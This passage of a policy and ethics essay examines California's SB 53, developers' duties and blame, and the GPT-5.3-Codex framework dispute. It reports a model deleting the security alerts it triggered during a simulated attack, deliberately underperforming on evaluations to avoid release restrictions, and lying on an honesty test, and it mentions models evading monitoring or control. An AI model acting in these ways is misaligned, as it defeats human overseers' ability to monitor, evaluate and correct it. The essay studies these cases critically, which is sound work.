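| Safety staff | Do not punish them for reporting serious dangers | Also give them an anonymous way to report |
| Fines for breaking the safety and disclosure rules | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

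A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must also help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without real supervision, or evade control. The hospital break-in in the earlier example, which closed the records system for two days, would fall well short of this definition.

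The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if someone dies or is injured. It also has to report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, but only when this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The state said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A similar rule for aircraft would not have required a report on the Lion Air flight that landed safely the day before the crash.

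OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The California Attorney General sued the company over the attack under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, whatever the developer's revenue.

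SB 53 would only partly help the engineer. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and only when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to act. She could therefore report the test result more safely, but the law would not protect her if she warned the public after the executives overruled her. Large developers must also share the anonymous reports with their officers and directors every quarter. A similar rule at Boeing might have brought a Boeing engineer's question about a faulty sensor to the company's officers and directors, even though colleagues had dismissed it.

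### Good faith and reasonable grounds

SB 53 forbids every frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so the exemption depends on what the developer believed and what it should have believed.

Suppose a company falsely tells the public that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. If the company knew the statement was false, it did not act in good faith. If it believed the statement because the model had failed when tested with a single prompt and no tools, it acted in good faith but probably not reasonably, at least in 2026. If no test available at the time would have revealed the ability, the exception protects the company.

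The exception therefore makes the knowledge condition part of the law, in a form close to the capacity view. Zimmerman and Rosen would excuse the company that trusted its weak test unless somebody there had once knowingly done wrong, but California's attorney general doesn't have to find any knowing wrongdoing. A company that lies and one that tests carelessly break the same rule, though they aren't equally to blame. They can be fined differently because the fine depends on how severe the violation was.

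What is "reasonable in the circumstances" also depends on a developer's capacity. A start-up with 20 employees might reasonably rely on a public benchmark to say that its model is safe, but OpenAI could hardly do the same, because it has the staff and money to check the claim itself.

The rule covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so a developer can break it with wording that is literally true. Boeing's description of MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim would be a problem under a similar rule. The rule is harder to apply when a developer never mentions a danger, unless the omission makes something else it said misleading. Large developers' duty to publish summaries of their assessments partly addresses this problem. They may black out details to protect security or trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as those concerns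 permit.

Oddly, SB 53 sets no fine for a smaller developer that breaks its rule against misleading statements. Legislators had good reason to spare small companies the work of writing frameworks and sending reports. But telling the truth takes no special skill or money, so a small company has no better excuse for lying than a large one. The state might still be able to act against a smaller developer under California's Unfair Competition Law.

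### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a model as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence of this capability but could not rule it out. The model successfully attacked 12 of 15 simulated networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. On one network it set off alerts, found a key in a log file and used the key to delete the alerts before completing the attack.

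The Midas Project, a non-profit group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of ignoring its own Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework calls for special safeguards on models with High cyber capability, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so if the group is right, OpenAI broke the law.

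OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

Critics didn't find the wording ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be blaming the text rather than admitting that it had not followed its plan. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That would have been easy, because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and there is a good case for treating a company's safety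 promises the same way. In OpenAI's favour, it disclosed its interpretation in the document it published with the model, which a company trying to hide a broken promise wouldn't usually do.

Even OpenAI's reading requires that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment. Some outside evidence supports the view that the model lacked this autonomy. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex did not complete any of the firm's long attack scenarios and repeatedly lost track of what it was doing between stages. But OpenAI also wrote that the results on the simulated networks suggested better long-range autonomy, and US government testers saw the model still making progress on hard tasks after tens of hours.

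OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out. It also had no robust way to rule out long-range autonomy, but it assumed that the model lacked it. Guerrero's principle about acting on a doubt would support assuming that the model had both, especially as the safeguards were meant for a model that might be hiding its abilities.

The good-faith exception may not protect OpenAI, because it applies to statements and the duty to follow the framework has no such exception. If the critics are right about the wording, OpenAI broke the law even if it sincerely misunderstood its own document. It would deserve much less blame for a sincere misunderstanding than for knowingly ignoring the framework and inventing an ambiguity afterwards.

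California has not publicly settled the question. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay that presents the Midas Project's side, Gallagher notes that no independent body resolves such disputes before a model goes on sale.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a new accusation the group made in September. In May, OpenAI had published another framework, under which it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Its reports on three later releases gave no tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied, and that its older framework remained the foundation of its approach. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework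 does not assess loss of control. This accusation looks stronger than the February one because anyone can see that the tiers are missing without measuring a model's autonomy. Even if OpenAI assigned them privately, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk.

In the February system card, five months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI warned that a model with High cyber capability could be dangerous to use even inside the company if it was also inclined to escape or to sabotage research. OpenAI therefore can't say that it had never considered the general danger.

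### Promising less and admitting less

SB 53 requires developers to follow frameworks that they write themselves. A company can be fined for breaking a strict promise, but it can avoid that risk by making a vague one. According to Gallagher, Anthropic responded to this just before the law took effect by publishing a separate, thinner framework for legal purposes, although it already had a detailed safety policy. The new framework had risk tiers but attached no binding safeguards to them. Vague promises don't reduce a company's moral responsibility, because it ought not to endanger people whether or not it has promised anything.

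Some duties also begin only when the developer decides that its model has a dangerous ability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. But any such rule rewards a developer for understating what its model can do, much as blaming developers less for dangers they didn't know about rewards them for not testing.

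xAI avoided a threshold in another way. In August 2025 it promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, and said the limit did not apply to coding models. An outside body that decided which tests applied to which models would have made this harder.

### Why the able might owe more

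The philosophical case for asking more of larger developers starts with David Miller's question in *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) of who should put right a bad situation. The job might fall to whoever caused it, is to blame for it, is best able to fix it, or has a special tie to the victims, such as kinship or nationality.

Suppose the intruder has just used the software company's model to break into the hospital. He is most to blame, but he won't help. The company can cut off his access within minutes, so under the capacity principle it should do so even if it did nothing wrong. Miller doesn't think this principle is enough on its own, because it leaves out how the problem arose. In his view, any of the four connections can make someone responsible, and when several people are connected to the problem, we have to judge whose connection is strongest.

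Capacity has two parts, how effective someone would be and how much of a burden the effort would be for them. The strongest swimmer on a beach, for example, may also have the most to lose by going in. OpenAI is better able than a start-up to monitor its models in training, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company said stronger security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI can bear that burden more easily than a start-up could bear a smaller one, which is a better reason for asking more of it than its greater ability to monitor.

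In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political theorist Iris Marion Young discusses injustices like sweatshop labour, which arise from the ordinary conduct of so many people that blaming any one of them seems misplaced. She argues that everyone who takes part shares a responsibility to change things, and she offers four grounds for deciding how much each should do.

| Ground | In the clothing trade | Applied to AI |
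| --- | --- | --- |
| Power | Large retailers can influence conditions in factories | Large developers decide what to test and when to release it |
| Privilege | Shoppers benefit from low prices, and many could pay more | Developers and their investors profit, and could give up some of it |
| Interest | Factory workers have the most to gain from change | Hospitals have much to gain from knowing what intruders' tools can do |
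| Collective ability | Unions and student groups are already organised | Developers already share information about threats through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum |

California's thresholds roughly follow the first two grounds, using computing power as a proxy for power and revenue as a proxy for privilege. Interest is a more surprising ground because it gives victims some responsibility. Workers know the factories best, and reforms designed without them may not help, but Young doesn't blame them for their conditions. SB 53 gives outsiders a small role by letting members of the public report incidents, but a hospital can't report an ability it doesn't know about.

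Young reserves blame for cases with an identifiable wrongdoer. Her grounds for assigning responsibility therefore fit the race between developers, in which each adds a little to a danger that none could remove alone. We can't use them to determine whether OpenAI broke its promise about GPT-5.3-Codex.

Hedlund and Persson apply similar reasoning to individual experts in *Expert Responsibility in AI Development* (2022). They argue that because AI experts understand and control the technology in ways that other people can't, the profession as a whole has some forward-looking responsibility for the effects of AI, including effects beyond the immediate concerns of a system's designers. But they warn that giving experts more responsibility can also give them more influence over decisions that belong to everyone.

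SB 53 lets developers write the safety standards because they know most about their models, but this also lets them decide how much risk the public should accept. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, defends the arrangement, arguing that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to set the best standards. Gallagher replies with the example of accounting. In the United States, a non-profit body of specialists writes the rules for companies' accounts under a federal regulator's oversight, so companies don't write the rules that auditors check them against. A similar body for AI could use experts' knowledge without letting their employers decide how much risk is acceptable.

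### Capacity and blame

Critics are right that being able to prevent a harm doesn't make anyone blameworthy for it, but this is only an objection to blaming people for their abilities. A strong swimmer has a duty to try to reach a drowning man, which a non-swimmer does not have, but she has done nothing wrong if she tries her best and fails.

Failing to meet a heavier duty is not necessarily worse than failing to meet a lighter one. Suppose a large developer ought to run ten tests before a release and a small one ought to run only the most basic test. The large developer runs nine, and the small one runs none. If neither has an excuse, the small developer seems at least as blameworthy, because it skipped the only test it had to run. The large developer may have more to repair, since its model may do far more damage, but it came closer to doing its duty.

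Greater capacity can still increase a developer's blame by removing an excuse. Under the formula that counts the cost of acting differently, a large company that skips a $100,000 test is more to blame than a small one that skips the same test, even though both had the same duty.

Knowledge affects both duty and blame. Sarch describes a duty to investigate, which an evaluator acquires when she sees a model delete the alerts it has set off. If she and a colleague who saw nothing both then approve the release, she is more to blame.

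Fines under SB 53 vary with the severity of the violation, but the $1 million maximum is the same for a company with $600 million in revenue as for the richest developer. Gallagher points out how little $1 million means to OpenAI, which she reports was worth $730 billion. A proportionate fine for someone with $500,000 would be about 70 cents. Fines that scaled with revenue would deter large companies better. A larger fine would not show that a company was more to blame, since it may take more to deter a richer company from the same breach.

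### Does scaling punish competence?

A developer that hires good testers will discover more dangers than a competitor with poor ones, and each discovery brings new duties. If duties grow with competence, companies have a reason not to improve their testing, and it seems unfair to ask the most of the companies that have made the most effort.

A developer's duties should depend on the testing ability it could reasonably have acquired. A developer with billions of dollars in revenue shouldn't escape the duty to test by sacking its testers, just as a hospital can't escape its duties to patients by employing unqualified surgeons. California's thresholds work this way because they are based on revenue and computing power, which don't fall when a developer closes its testing department.

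Business critics have the opposite worry, that heavier duties protect large companies from competition. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the changes OpenAI wants could create a "moat" around established developers if they ever applied to smaller ones. OpenAI itself argued in 2025 that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura accepts that the protections may be necessary. His objection supports scaling the duties so that the expensive ones apply only to developers above a threshold.

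Falling below a threshold doesn't excuse a developer from all responsibility, however. If a small company can't afford to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, it should release a less powerful model or ask a better-equipped laboratory to do the testing.

### What revenue and computing power miss

Neither of California's measures is a good indicator of a developer's ability to prevent harm. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing is not a large developer under SB 53. A company with high revenue may have spent it all on computing power and have few people who understand security. Counting affiliates' revenue does stop a big company from avoiding the duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

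Computing power is also an uncertain guide to danger, because good elicitation can improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times more computing power. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations is well below California's threshold, but with good elicitation it might perform like a model trained with 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶ operations that lacks such elicitation. The European threshold would cover this model, but also many that pose little danger.

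The California Legislature noted that smaller developers' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this. Revenue and computing power meet both criteria fairly well, which is the main argument for keeping them in the definitions.

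A threshold based on what a model can do would match the danger better, but the developer usually runs the tests and would benefit from a low score. The model may also lower its own score. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex before its release and found that it sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, its written reasoning included the idea that a poor score would help it avoid restrictions on its release.
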